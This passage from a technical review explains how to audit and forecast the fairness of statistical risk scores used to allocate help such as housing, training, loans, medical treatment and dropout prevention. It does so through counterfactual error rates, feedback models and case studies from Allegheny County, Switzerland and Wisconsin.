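Wilder and Welle tested the design on Allegheny County records of 9,213 people eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail, using simulated treatment effects. The lottery could reach 90% as many people in need as strict targeting, while requiring about 1.5 to 3 times the sample of an ordinary randomised trial. The usual alternative, a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a strict threshold, required 4 to 10 times the sample and measured the effect only at the threshold. These figures are for treatment effects, whereas counterfactual error rates involve only Y0, so an audit of those rates needs some flagged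 people to go without help but does not need unflagged people to receive it.

With a staggered rollout, nobody has to miss out permanently. Schools that get the programme later provide untreated outcomes, as long as those outcomes happen before the programme reaches them. If the agency draws the order by lot, the later schools should be similar to the earlier ones.

Waiting lists can also be used to estimate outcomes without the intervention. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning applicants to priority queues at random, with riskier applicants more likely to join the top queue. Places go to the top queue first, and within each queue to whoever arrived first. If arrival times are unrelated to outcomes among people with the same records, who gets help is also random among those people,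 so the three estimators apply.

That condition can fail if, for example, more people apply for housing in a recession, when their prospects are also worse. Then only the choice of queue is random, and the analyst can estimate the effect of help only for people whose queue determined whether they got it. This estimate is useful evidence about the programme, but it does not give error rates for a whole group. The design also assumes that outcomes depend on whether people get help and not on how long they wait, which is doubtful for homeless people.

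### Bounds for unrecorded reasons

If an agency cannot randomise and suspects that its records are incomplete, it can report a range of estimates. Suppose that, without help, the people it helped would have had between 0.75 and 1.25 times the risk of unhelped people with the same records. For flagged people in the example, that means a risk between 45% and 75%. The true positive rate is then between 71% and 73% in group A, and between 67% and 76% in group B. The range is wider for group B because the agency helped more people in that group, so more of their outcomes without help are unknown. Because the ranges overlap, an auditor could not say that the model serves either group worse.

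Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop estimators for such ranges. They apply the estimators to 372,346 personal loan applications at an Australian bank, which sees whether an applicant defaults only if it funds the loan. The bank funded about a third of the applications. Among these, the credit score's mean squared error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes. Explaining this gap away would require unfunded applicants to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same records. People who know the lending business would have to judge whether that is plausible.

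The choice of measure also mattered. By AUC, the score performed about equally well for both income groups, at 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group.

Choosing how far to let the risks differ is the hard part. One guide is to leave out each recorded characteristic in turn and see how much its absence matters, as *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods* does. An unrecorded characteristic is unlikely to matter more than the most important recorded one, though it could. Rambachan and colleagues show how to narrow the range when cases go to decision-makers at random and some decision-makers intervene less often than others.

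### The Allegheny County test

Coston and colleagues tried the doubly robust method on their records of more than 30,000 Allegheny County hotline calls, each with over 1,000 features. The outcome was again a new referral within six months. They trained an ordinary model on the recorded outcomes of all calls and a counterfactual model on only the calls that the county had screened out, so the counterfactual model estimated the risk without an investigation.

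| Evaluated against | Model that appeared better |
|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all calls | Ordinary |
| Recorded outcomes of screened-out calls only | Neither |
| Doubly robust estimates for all calls | Counterfactual |

The standard evaluation, in the first row, favoured the ordinary model because investigations had lowered the risk in both its training data and the test data. The ordinary model had learned to give low scores to the kinds of families that investigations had helped. The second evaluation could not show this because it excluded those families.

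The calibration results by race, described earlier, fit this pattern. The counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated against recorded outcomes but well calibrated for both Black and white families in the doubly robust evaluation. The ordinary model underestimated risk for both groups. A county relying on the standard audit would have rejected the better model, partly on grounds of fairness.

These conclusions need an independent check because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. For those families, the doubly robust estimate is the counterfactual model's own prediction. In simulated data, where the true answers were known, the doubly robust evaluation came closest to them. For the real calls, Coston and colleagues used the caseworkers' later decisions as a check.

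After screening in a call, caseworkers decide whether to offer the family services and whether to place the child outside the home. If they judge risk competently, risk should be higher among families who reach each later step. The counterfactual model's scores rose in that order. The ordinary model rated more of the screened-out families as high-risk than families in any other category.

The county screens in about half of all calls. If it had used the counterfactual model to choose that half, it would have caught 73% of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. The ordinary model would have caught just over half of them, about as many as choosing calls at random. The difference was even larger for families whom caseworkers accepted for services. Among investigated families, the counterfactual model predicted placement with an AUC of 0.62, while the ordinary model's AUC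 was 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

This is good evidence that the ordinary model would have missed many of the families who most worried caseworkers, but weaker evidence about fairness. A placement is a decision, so if caseworkers are too quick to remove Black children, a model with the same bias would do well on this check. The features also included call workers' ratings of risk and danger, which makes some agreement with caseworkers likely, although both models had these ratings.

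### Small and intersecting groups

A model can work well on average for women and for Black patients but still fail Black women. Checking for this requires dividing people by several characteristics at once, which quickly makes the groups small. If group B in the worked example had 100 members instead of 1,000, only six flagged people would have gone without help, and each would count five times. Only seven unflagged people would have a bad outcome.

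Wastvedt and colleagues encountered this problem with a model used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a specialised hospital. They divided 3,519 patients into six groups by age and race. Error rates differed mostly by age, with some differences by race within each age band. They had too few cases among younger Black patients to calculate a confidence interval for the false negative rate.

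Small samples can also make a fair model look unfair. Wastvedt and colleagues measure unfairness by the average and the largest absolute gap between any two groups. Absolute gaps cannot be negative, so random errors add up instead of cancelling, and in simulations with small samples the measures overstated the unfairness of a nearly fair model. Their significance test starts by assuming that the unfairness exceeds a limit the user has chosen, and the model passes only if the data show otherwise. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the COVID-19 model failed on both the average and the largest gap.

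In later work on the same model, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, use information from all patients to estimate each group's rate:

group FNR = overall FNR × (group's share of missed cases) / (group's share of all cases).

"Cases" here are people who would have the bad outcome without treatment. If a group accounts for 10% of cases but 20% of the cases the model misses, its false negative rate is twice the overall rate. The analyst can estimate these shares from every patient's characteristics, and can add records of other patients that contain no outcomes.

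The new method gave a much more precise estimate of the false negative rate for Black patients, although the model had missed only 11 recorded cases among them. It did not give a useful estimate for the smallest group, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who were 1.5% of the sample. The older method had estimated their rate at an implausible 100%, and the new method's confidence interval ran from 0% to 100%.

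The extra precision depends on also assuming that group membership gives no additional information about untreated risk once the recorded characteristics are known. The estimates remained reliable in simulations where this was false. The assumption is still awkward for a fairness audit, because one reason to run an audit is the suspicion that a group's records understate its need.

All these methods require the auditor to name the groups in advance. Neher and Wolfson instead search for groups that a model predicts badly. Their "unfairness tree" makes a doubly robust estimate of each person's untreated outcome, splits people by the characteristic along which these estimates diverge most from the model's scores, and repeats the process within each resulting group. It stops when the differences could easily be due to chance. In simulations with 1,000 people, it made a split 4.8% of the time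 when the model was equally good for everyone and 94% of the time when the miscalibration was large, but it usually missed small problems.

They also applied it to 30,510 heart-attack patients from a trial that randomly assigned two clot-dissolving drugs, which made the assumptions about treatment credible. Six models for predicting death had similar overall accuracy, but the trees identified large groups with too many or too few predicted deaths, most defined by three or more characteristics. Because the method searches for the largest discrepancies, it tends to exaggerate them, so an auditor should measure them again in new data. Neher and Wolfson did this with a held-out fifth of the patients, and many of the patterns reappeared.

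Some software that offers "counterfactual" fairness measures estimates the effect of changing a person's group, not the effect of withholding the intervention. One component of *FairLogue* (2026), a toolkit for auditing medical models across intersecting groups, estimates how error rates would vary if people were assigned to groups at random. It does not change the help they receive, so it does not correct for the effect of an intervention. Coston and colleagues give a reason to avoid such comparisons when allocating help. A girl may be likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers supported her less than they would have supported a boy. If the school treated her as though she had always been a boy, it might conclude that she does not need a tutor.

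## Forecasting the gap between groups before deployment

An agency about to adopt a model will want to know whether the outcome gap will widen or narrow once staff act on the scores. Even counterfactual error rates can't show this, because they measure errors in the flags, not the effects of the help that follows. Zezulka and Genin propose comparing today's gap with the gap likely to exist after deployment, which they call prospective fairness. Their approach allows different measures of inequality, and their main example uses the difference between women and men in the share who become long-term unemployed.

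### The calculation

Suppose an employment office has 400 training places for 2,000 people, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of group A and 30% of group B are at high risk of long-term unemployment. Without training, 60% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people would become long-term unemployed. Training lowers these rates to 40% and 15%. Caseworkers currently ignore risk when they hand out places, so a fifth of the people at each risk level get one. The office plans to buy a model and use it to give all the places to high-risk people, which would cover half of them.

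The analyst first uses existing records and the methods in the previous section to estimate how each type of person fares with and without training, then specifies what share of each type will get training under the plan. Half of the high-risk people will have a rate of 40% and half a rate of 60%, which averages 50%, while the low-risk people will stay at 20%. Finally, the analyst averages these rates for each group, weighted by its mix of types. Group A's predicted rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%, and group B's is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%.

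In symbols, for a group a, types of person x and interventions d (including no intervention),

predicted rate = sum over x and d of P(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P(x | a) × Pnew(d | a, x).

The first two terms come from records made before deployment. Only the last one describes the planned system.

| | Current practice | All places to high-risk people | Same, with 200 places per group |
|---|---|---|---|
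| Group A | 37.5% | 35% | 36% |
| Group B | 30.1% | 29% | 28% |
| Outcome gap | 7.4 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| Both groups together | 33.8% | 32% | 32% |

The plan lowers both rates and narrows the gap. Splitting the places equally, as demographic parity would require, prevents just as much unemployment but widens the gap, because 50 places move from group A to group B.

The analyst has to estimate the effects separately for each group. If the training had no effect on high-risk people in group A, perhaps because the classes clashed with childcare, the plan would widen the gap from 9.4 points to 11. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) notes more generally that equal treatment doesn't produce equal outcomes when groups face different constraints or respond differently.

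An agency can also build the forecast into its choice of policy. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) counts a policy as fair if the groups' average scores differ by no more than a chosen limit after the policy has taken effect.

### Five assumptions

Zezulka and Genin prove that the formula gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Consistency: the outcome on record for a person is the one that goes with the intervention that person actually got.
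- Unconfoundedness: the records contain everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, before and after deployment.
- No unprecedented decisions: the new policy gives an intervention only to kinds of people who sometimes got it before. If no woman has ever taken a course, the records can't show how it would work for women.
- Stable effects: each intervention works as well as before for the same kind of person. This fails if a course mainly moves its graduates ahead of other applicants, since it would then do little once everyone had taken it.
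- No feedback: the people who arrive after deployment have the same mix of characteristics as those who came before.

A recession could make several of these assumptions false at once. Zezulka and Genin don't regard that as an objection, because the forecast is meant to isolate the effect of the policy with other conditions held fixed.

The forecast also requires a guess about how staff will use the scores, which can't be obtained from earlier records. If caseworkers in the example followed the model for only half of the places and assigned the rest as before, the gap would be 6.7 points instead of 6. If they ignored the model, as caseworkers in the pilot described earlier largely did, the gap would stay at 7.4 points. Running the forecast for several levels of compliance is therefore sensible.

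### The Swiss unemployment study

Zezulka and Genin tried the method on records of 100,120 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, because the language regions assign people to programmes differently, and dropped people who found work before a programme would have begun. That left 64,296 people, and they simulated the policies on half of them. They defined long-term unemployment as twelve months without work after the programme starts, and the rate was 43.6% for women and 39.7% for men.

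About a quarter of these people had taken part in one of six kinds of programme. Vocational and computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by about 5. Job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points, yet 70% of participants were in job-search programmes.

The study compares two ways of using a risk score. The employment service in Flanders, Belgium, contacts the people at highest risk first. Austria's service planned to focus on people with middling prospects, because it judged that the rest either don't need support or won't gain enough from it. The Austrian score also included an "obligation to care" factor that lowered the predicted prospects of women only. Withholding help from people with the worst scores could therefore penalise women a second time for their caring duties.

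In the simulation, the Flemish policy fills places in order of risk, and the Austrian one starts with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles. One scheme then gives each person the programme that should work best for them, if it has room, and another assigns programmes at random. The two schemes are meant to bracket what real caseworkers would do. Zezulka and Genin repeated the simulations with risk scores constrained to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, and with up to five times as many places. The last three columns below show the gender gap in percentage points.

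| Who goes first | Programme | Places | Overall rate | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | Best | Existing | 38.6% | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | Best | Existing | 38.6% | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Highest risk | Random | Existing | 40.0% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Middle risk | Random | Existing | 40.2% | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest risk | Best | Five times | 34.6% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
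| Middle risk | Best | Five times | 34.6% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Highest risk | Random | Five times | 38.3% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Middle risk | Random | Five times | 38.3% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The overall rate was initially 41.4%, with a gap of 3.9 points between groups. The unconstrained scores leave the smallest gap in every row.

The constraints hinder targeting because women in these records really were at higher risk. At a cut-off of 50%, the unconstrained scores flagged women more often than men by 12 percentage points. The constraints lower women's scores towards men's, which understates women's risk. Women then move back in the queue, and men and women take roughly equal numbers of places on the effective courses. Both sexes benefit by similar amounts, so the gap hardly changes. In the first row, the equal opportunity constraint raises the women's rate from 40.4% to 40.9% and lowers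 the men's from 37.2% to 36.8%.

According to the paper's abstract, the constraints also undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall, but the paper's tables don't support this. The overall rate differs by at most 0.1 points between constrained and unconstrained scores, so the constraints mainly moved help from women to men.

The results also count against the Austrian argument that starting with the middle group is more efficient. Doing so never produced a lower overall rate than starting with the people at highest risk, and without a constraint it always left a slightly larger gender gap. Matching people to the right programme did lower the overall rate, by about 1.5 points with existing places and 3.7 points with five times as many. When places went to the highest-risk people first and matching was good, the gap between Swiss citizens and non-citizens fell from 15.8 points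 to 9.5.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. With existing places, the constraints change the gap by less than a point, and Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in their estimates of what works for whom. They used the same estimates to choose each person's best programme and to predict the result, which probably exaggerates the gains from matching. The results for five times as many places depend heavily on the programmes' effects staying the same as places are added, which might not happen if many more people with new computer skills compete for the same jobs.

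The finding about constraints also depends on how the score is used. Most of the programmes worked slightly better for women, and people with high scores got help sooner. If an office instead withheld training from people with high scores, understating women's risk would get more women into training. Zezulka and Genin accept that fairness constraints don't always make matters worse, and ask only that an agency forecast a constraint's effect before imposing it.

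### When the same people return

Zezulka and Genin concede that their "no feedback" assumption is strictly false. Caseworkers' decisions affect people who find jobs, and some of those people later lose their jobs and register again. They hope the effect is small because far more people are in work than out of it. A school can't rely on this reasoning because it scores the same pupils every year, and last year's tutoring affects this year's marks.

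Suppose that everyone in the training example returns for a second round, and half of those who got training have moved from high to low risk. High-risk people now make up 37.5% of group A and 22.5% of group B. The 400 places cover two-thirds of these high-risk people, so the rates fall to 30% and 26%. The gap is now 4 points, but an analyst who assumed no feedback would have predicted that it would stay at 6. That prediction would be right if the benefit of training wore off before people returned.

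Researchers usually model repeated decisions as a Markov decision process, in which each decision changes the conditions for the next. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) notes that the choice of objective in such models greatly affects long-run inequality. The assumption about how people change matters at least as much, and in most of this work the researchers choose it themselves.

### A loan that can help or harm

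Much of the research on delayed effects goes back to a lending model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A bank sets a minimum credit score for each of two groups. In the paper's simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. An applicant whom the bank refuses keeps the same score. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change for a borrower is

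75 × ρ − 150 × (1 − ρ),

which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only when ρ is above 80%. If a default costs ten times as much, ρ must be above 91%.

A bank that only wants profit therefore refuses some people whom a loan would help on average, but it doesn't lower either group's average score. If a fairness constraint makes the bank lend more to the disadvantaged group, that group's average rises at first. Past a certain point, the extra loans go to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, and the average starts to fall. With enough of these loans, it ends up lower than it was before any lending.

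Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent so cautiously that demographic parity no longer lowered their average score. Equal opportunity didn't lower it in either case, but they prove that it can in others, and that it can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone.

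These results depend on the assumption that refusal does not lower an applicant's credit score. Suppose it lowered the score by 50 points, because people without credit fell behind on other bills. Anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying would then be better off with a loan, and much of the lending that looked harmful would do less harm than refusal. Liu and colleagues mention that the model can account for harm from refusal. They also show that if the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, fairness constraints cause harm in fewer situations.

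Unlike a loan, tutoring rarely harms a pupil who doesn't need it. Where that is true, giving a group too much help doesn't harm its members, though it may waste places that others need. The lending result applies better to interventions that can backfire, such as the Swiss job-search programmes or an investigation of a family.

Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's improvement instead of imposing a fairness constraint, while limiting how much profit the bank loses. This requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect people, but so does knowing whether a fairness constraint will do harm.

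The rules for what happens after a decision can matter more than the decision itself. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) models a similar loan decision repeated over time, with one threshold for everyone. Paying on time raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan by k, and paying late lowers it by c times k. For a borrower with repayment chance π, the expected change is k × [(1 + c) × π − c], so people who start with better chances gain more. If c is 2, a borrower with a 90% chance gains 0.7k on average, while one with a 70% chance gains 0.1k.

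Zhang and Hosoi show that, under some conditions, no threshold can narrow the gap between groups without harming the better-off group. Reducing the penalty for late payment can narrow the gap. With c at 0.5, for example, the same two borrowers would gain 0.85k and 0.55k. An agency whose forecast shows a gap under every threshold should therefore look at what happens to people after the decision.

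### Repeated help for job seekers

*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023) simulates an employment service over hundreds of rounds. The Austrian system inspired the simulation, but all the data are artificial. Each job seeker has two skills, and members of the privileged group have more of one on average. Employers see both skills, while the service sees only the one that doesn't differ between groups, though it may also use group membership. The service predicts who will find work quickly and refits its model as new records come in.

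Three assumptions determine how the population changes. Help raises both skills towards a ceiling, and people already close to it gain less. People with poor predicted prospects leave the market for five rounds of longer help, so a single referral raises their skills six times instead of once. Whenever someone finds a job, a new person takes their place, drawn from an outside population whose skills never change.

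The difference in average skill between the groups shrank in every version of the simulation when the service used group membership, though it never disappeared. In most versions, it barely changed when the service ignored membership. The privileged group's advantage was in the skill the service couldn't observe, so the service could use group membership to help estimate that skill. It then classed more members of the other group as having poor prospects, and in most versions this meant they got more help. This agrees with the Swiss study, where more help went to women when the scores reflected their higher risk.

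The approach misclassifies some people because of their group. When employers were unbiased, 10% to 20% of the people classed as having poor prospects had good ones, and would have been classed correctly if they had belonged to the other group. The share was about twice as high when employers favoured the privileged group. These people spent five rounds off the job market. How much that matters depends on whether the longer help justifies the delay.

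In one version, the gap narrowed because the average skill of the privileged group's remaining job seekers fell. The service ignored group membership and helped only people with good prospects, while employers favoured the privileged group. The most skilled members of that group found jobs almost at once, and the less skilled ones remained. This is a composition effect like the one in the resit class. The effect also disappeared when Scher and colleagues removed the five-round wait.

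The same problem affects the study's main measure, which covers only people still looking for work. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the underprivileged group made up about 80% of that pool but only half of the outside population. A smaller skill difference within the pool doesn't show that the groups' chances of employment have converged, and the paper leaves the effect on each group's employment to future work. Someone adapting the model to forecast an outcome gap should follow everyone who enters, including those who find jobs. The model also holds the outside population fixed, so it can't represent lasting change in the groups themselves.

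### When a fairer policy also costs less

Agencies often assume that greater fairness means worse performance. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when this trade-off disappears after decisions have changed the people who apply. They start with the policies that offer the best trade-offs between a lender's losses and fairness on existing data. They then let each policy change its applicants' scores and evaluate it again on the changed scores.

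The model uses the rules of Liu and colleagues, except that a refusal can lower an applicant's score. Suppose that a default costs the lender five times the profit on a repaid loan, so the lender breaks even on applicants with an 83.3% chance of repaying. Lending to one of these applicants earns nothing on average the first time. But if repaying raises that person's chance to 90%, the next loan earns an average of 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the person defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The expected gain in the second round is therefore 0.33 times that profit, which a lender looking only at today's data would miss.

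Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender can improve on a policy that gives fairness little or no weight when accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them cheaper to serve later than refusing them would. Some fairer policy then does at least as well on both profit and fairness after deployment, and better on one. This holds when fairness means lowering the rejection rate of the worst-off group without raising anyone else's. If fairness instead means equal rejection rates, the lender may also turn away good applicants from the better-off group, and the gains from the disadvantaged group must outweigh that loss for the result to hold.

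In simulations with American credit scores, they did not. White applicants made up 88% of the data, and under the equal-rates version the lender's losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. Under the worst-off-group version, the best policies lowered the minimum score for Black applicants and left the one for white applicants unchanged. How far they lowered it depended on how many points repayment was assumed to add to a borrower's score. With no weight on fairness, the minimum for Black applicants was about 655. When a default lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, the lowest weight on fairness that no fairer policy could beat put that minimum at about 620 if repayment added 37.5 points, 580 if it added 75 and 550 if it added 150.

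The comparison counts only the lender's losses on the changed population. Loans below the break-even point also lose money in the first round, and a lender deciding whether the policy is profitable would have to include those losses. The model covers only one change in scores, so it can't show whether the advantage grows or fades.

A fairer policy that saves the decision-maker money may still harm the people it accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which repayment never raised a score and default lowered it by 150 points. Giving more weight to fairness led the lender to accept more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their average chance of repaying fell. The fairer policies brought no gain when the researchers measured the lender's loss by profit on its loans, but they appeared to improve when the measure was accuracy, because applicants who had defaulted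 were now easy to reject correctly. The harmful programme in the earlier table raised the model's accuracy in much the same way.

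## Testing whether the intervention helps each group

A group's figures can also get worse because the intervention is failing it. The help may not work for that group, or may harm the people who get it. It may draw staff away from members the model didn't flag. Being flagged can also harm people if teachers or officials expect less of them as a result.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 pupils, and without help 300 in group A and 200 in group B would fail to graduate. A district flags 200 pupils in each group, and 120 of the 200 flagged in each group would fail without help. In group B, the help prevents 90 of those 120 failures. The table shows some possible outcomes for group A.

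| What happens in group A | Failures among flagged pupils in A | Failures among other pupils in A | Rate in A | Rate in B | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme in either group | 120 | 180 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Help works as well as in B | 30 | 180 | 21% | 11% | 10 points |
| Help prevents only 30 failures | 90 | 180 | 27% | 11% | 16 points |
| Help causes 20 extra failures | 140 | 180 | 32% | 11% | 21 points |
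| Help works as in B, but 40 other pupils fail because teachers have less time for them | 30 | 220 | 25% | 11% | 14 points |
| Help works as in B, but 50 flagged pupils fail because teachers expect less of them | 80 | 180 | 26% | 11% | 15 points |

When the help prevents only 30 failures in group A, the gap grows from 10 points to 16, although the district flags both groups at the same rate and both do better than before. Of the flagged pupils, 45% in group A and 15% in group B then fail, so an auditor relying on observed predictive values would think the flags worked better for group A. In the last two rows, group A also does better than it would with no programme, so comparing its rate before and after would miss the damage.

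An agency may design help in a way that suits one group less. In *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, Idan and Li (2025) give a hypothetical marketing example. A retailer promotes a new service by sending coupons to Black customers and others at equal rates, but the coupons are for a premium grocery chain with no shops in Black neighbourhoods, so fewer Black customers sign up. Idan and Li hold the company responsible for this disparity even though it results from customers' own choices, because otherwise a company could exclude a group by making an offer its members don't want. By the same reasoning, a school should count pupils who never came to tutoring when it works out whether the tutoring helped their group.

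### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can harm a group and still appear accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. These patients have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit.

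Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All survivors | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
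| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, goes up. If the hospital had instead treated only the fast-growing tumours, it would have spared as many people the side effects without any extra deaths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues extend the earlier AUC result, which was for doctors who treat high-risk patients, to doctors who treat only patients with a good prognosis. They again assume that there are two kinds of patient in fixed proportions and that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. If the treatment never lowers either kind of patient's chance of a good outcome, the AUC after deployment will be the same as before or higher. The new policy changes treatment for only one kind of patient. Either patients with a good prognosis gain a useful treatment or patients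 with a bad prognosis lose one, and both changes widen the gap between the two groups' chances of a good outcome. A rise in the AUC therefore means that the policy helped patients if doctors previously treated no one, and harmed them if doctors previously treated everyone.

The AUC compares patients with each other, whereas a policy's benefit depends on how patients fare compared with how they would have fared without it. Good accuracy after deployment is therefore not evidence of benefit, and neither is good accuracy before deployment, because the conditions for harm do not depend on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated only treatments that help on average and still found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. These policies did not require treatment effects that were extreme or differed greatly between patients.

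Such policies can perpetuate past neglect of a protected group. If a hospital has long undertreated one group, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for members of that group than for similar patients in other groups. Doctors who reserve treatment for people with a good prognosis will then withhold it from that group, and the bad outcomes that follow will seem to confirm the predictions. Doctors do sometimes ration treatment by prognosis. For example, they use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook too aggressively, because they expect the treatment to be futile.

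### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Perdomo and colleagues assessed the accuracy of Wisconsin's early-warning system separately from its effect on graduation. Among about 215,000 pupils scored in eighth grade, nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The system's AUC was 0.80.

The ranking was less fair between groups. The score, a predicted chance of graduating, was too low for everyone, especially white pupils. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-white pupils with a score of about 0.6. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score up would therefore reach white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out. Pupils with disabilities and pupils from low-income families were at a similar disadvantage.

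Effective help for white pupils could also produce this pattern by raising their graduation rate above what the model predicted. But the help would need to have raised their chance of graduating by about 25 percentage points more than it raised non-white pupils' chance, which is more than twice the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect of a high-risk label.

To estimate that effect, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. The system puts a margin of error, usually about 0.03, on either side of each score. It labels a pupil high risk if the whole range is below 0.785, low risk if the whole range is above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The cut-offs are therefore at scores of about 0.755 and 0.815. Pupils just above and just below a cut-off get different labels but should otherwise be alike, and the researchers found similar attendance, family income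 and racial mix on both sides. Any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the label.

The table gives the estimated change in on-time graduation, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It covers the 2,746 pupils within 0.01 of the first cut-off and the 1,888 within 0.01 of the second.

| Pupils | Moderate instead of low risk | High instead of moderate risk |
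|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) | 4.8 (−2.0 to 11.6) |
| Girls | 0.1 (−7.5 to 7.8) | −0.1 (−10 to 10) |
| Non-white pupils | 1.2 (−5.8 to 8.2) | 1.8 (−7.0 to 10.7) |
| Pupils who qualify for free or reduced-price lunch | 4.4 (−1.3 to 10.2) | 2.8 (−5.0 to 10.6) |

Intervals this wide could hide large differences between groups, though Perdomo and colleagues see no reason to think that the effect differs. If the overall effect of a high-risk label is roughly an average of the effects on each group, the table implies a gain of 8 or 9 points for boys and for white pupils, compared with about zero for girls and 2 points for non-white pupils. The difference by race would widen the racial gap in graduation. The data neither establish these differences nor rule them out. Even the overall estimate is fragile, falling to 2.4 points when the comparison includes pupils within 0.02 of the cut-off.

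The estimate also combines all of a label's effects, good and bad. Wisconsin did not prescribe how schools should respond to a high-risk label and, as Liu and colleagues note, did not systematically record what help followed, so nobody can separate the effect of extra help from the effect of being labelled. Some former pupils believe the label does harm. Kennise Perry, who thinks her schools probably considered her high-risk, told The Markup, a news outlet that investigated the system, that with such labels "you're not even giving them a chance". Her view is a reason to measure the effect of labelling, but it doesn't show how large that effect is.

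Randomised trials of other early-warning systems have not found large benefits either. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that covered 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. About half of the schools were assigned to adopt a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no detectable improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

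### Targeting schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have done as well without individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, school size and local incomes. They then used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk from a test set of about 40,000. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among those selected with the full model and 68% among those selected with the school-level model. If help adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating, it will produce the same number of extra graduates in either group, because nearly every pupil's chance can rise by that much.

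This argument assumes that help adds the same number of points for everyone. If help instead prevented a quarter of failures to graduate on time, it would prevent about 98 among 1,000 pupils chosen by the full model, compared with 80 among 1,000 chosen by the school-level model. The regression discontinuity can't show which assumption is right, because it measures the effect only near the cut-offs. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the pupils chosen by school might respond better to help, because their higher test scores and attendance put them closer to graduating.

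Targeting schools rather than individual pupils also takes less data, avoids labeling individuals, and allows for measures such as smaller classes that can't go to one pupil at a time. Five schools account for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts, and more than two-thirds of their pupils are Black or Hispanic, so extra resources there would reach groups that the individual scores ranked too low.

The school-level model mainly disadvantages struggling pupils in successful schools. The full model gave about 10% of the test pupils less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school-level model did not place them in its high-risk group. The full model also selected a higher proportion of boys (63%) than the school-level model (52.5%).

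### Trials of risk scores in child protection

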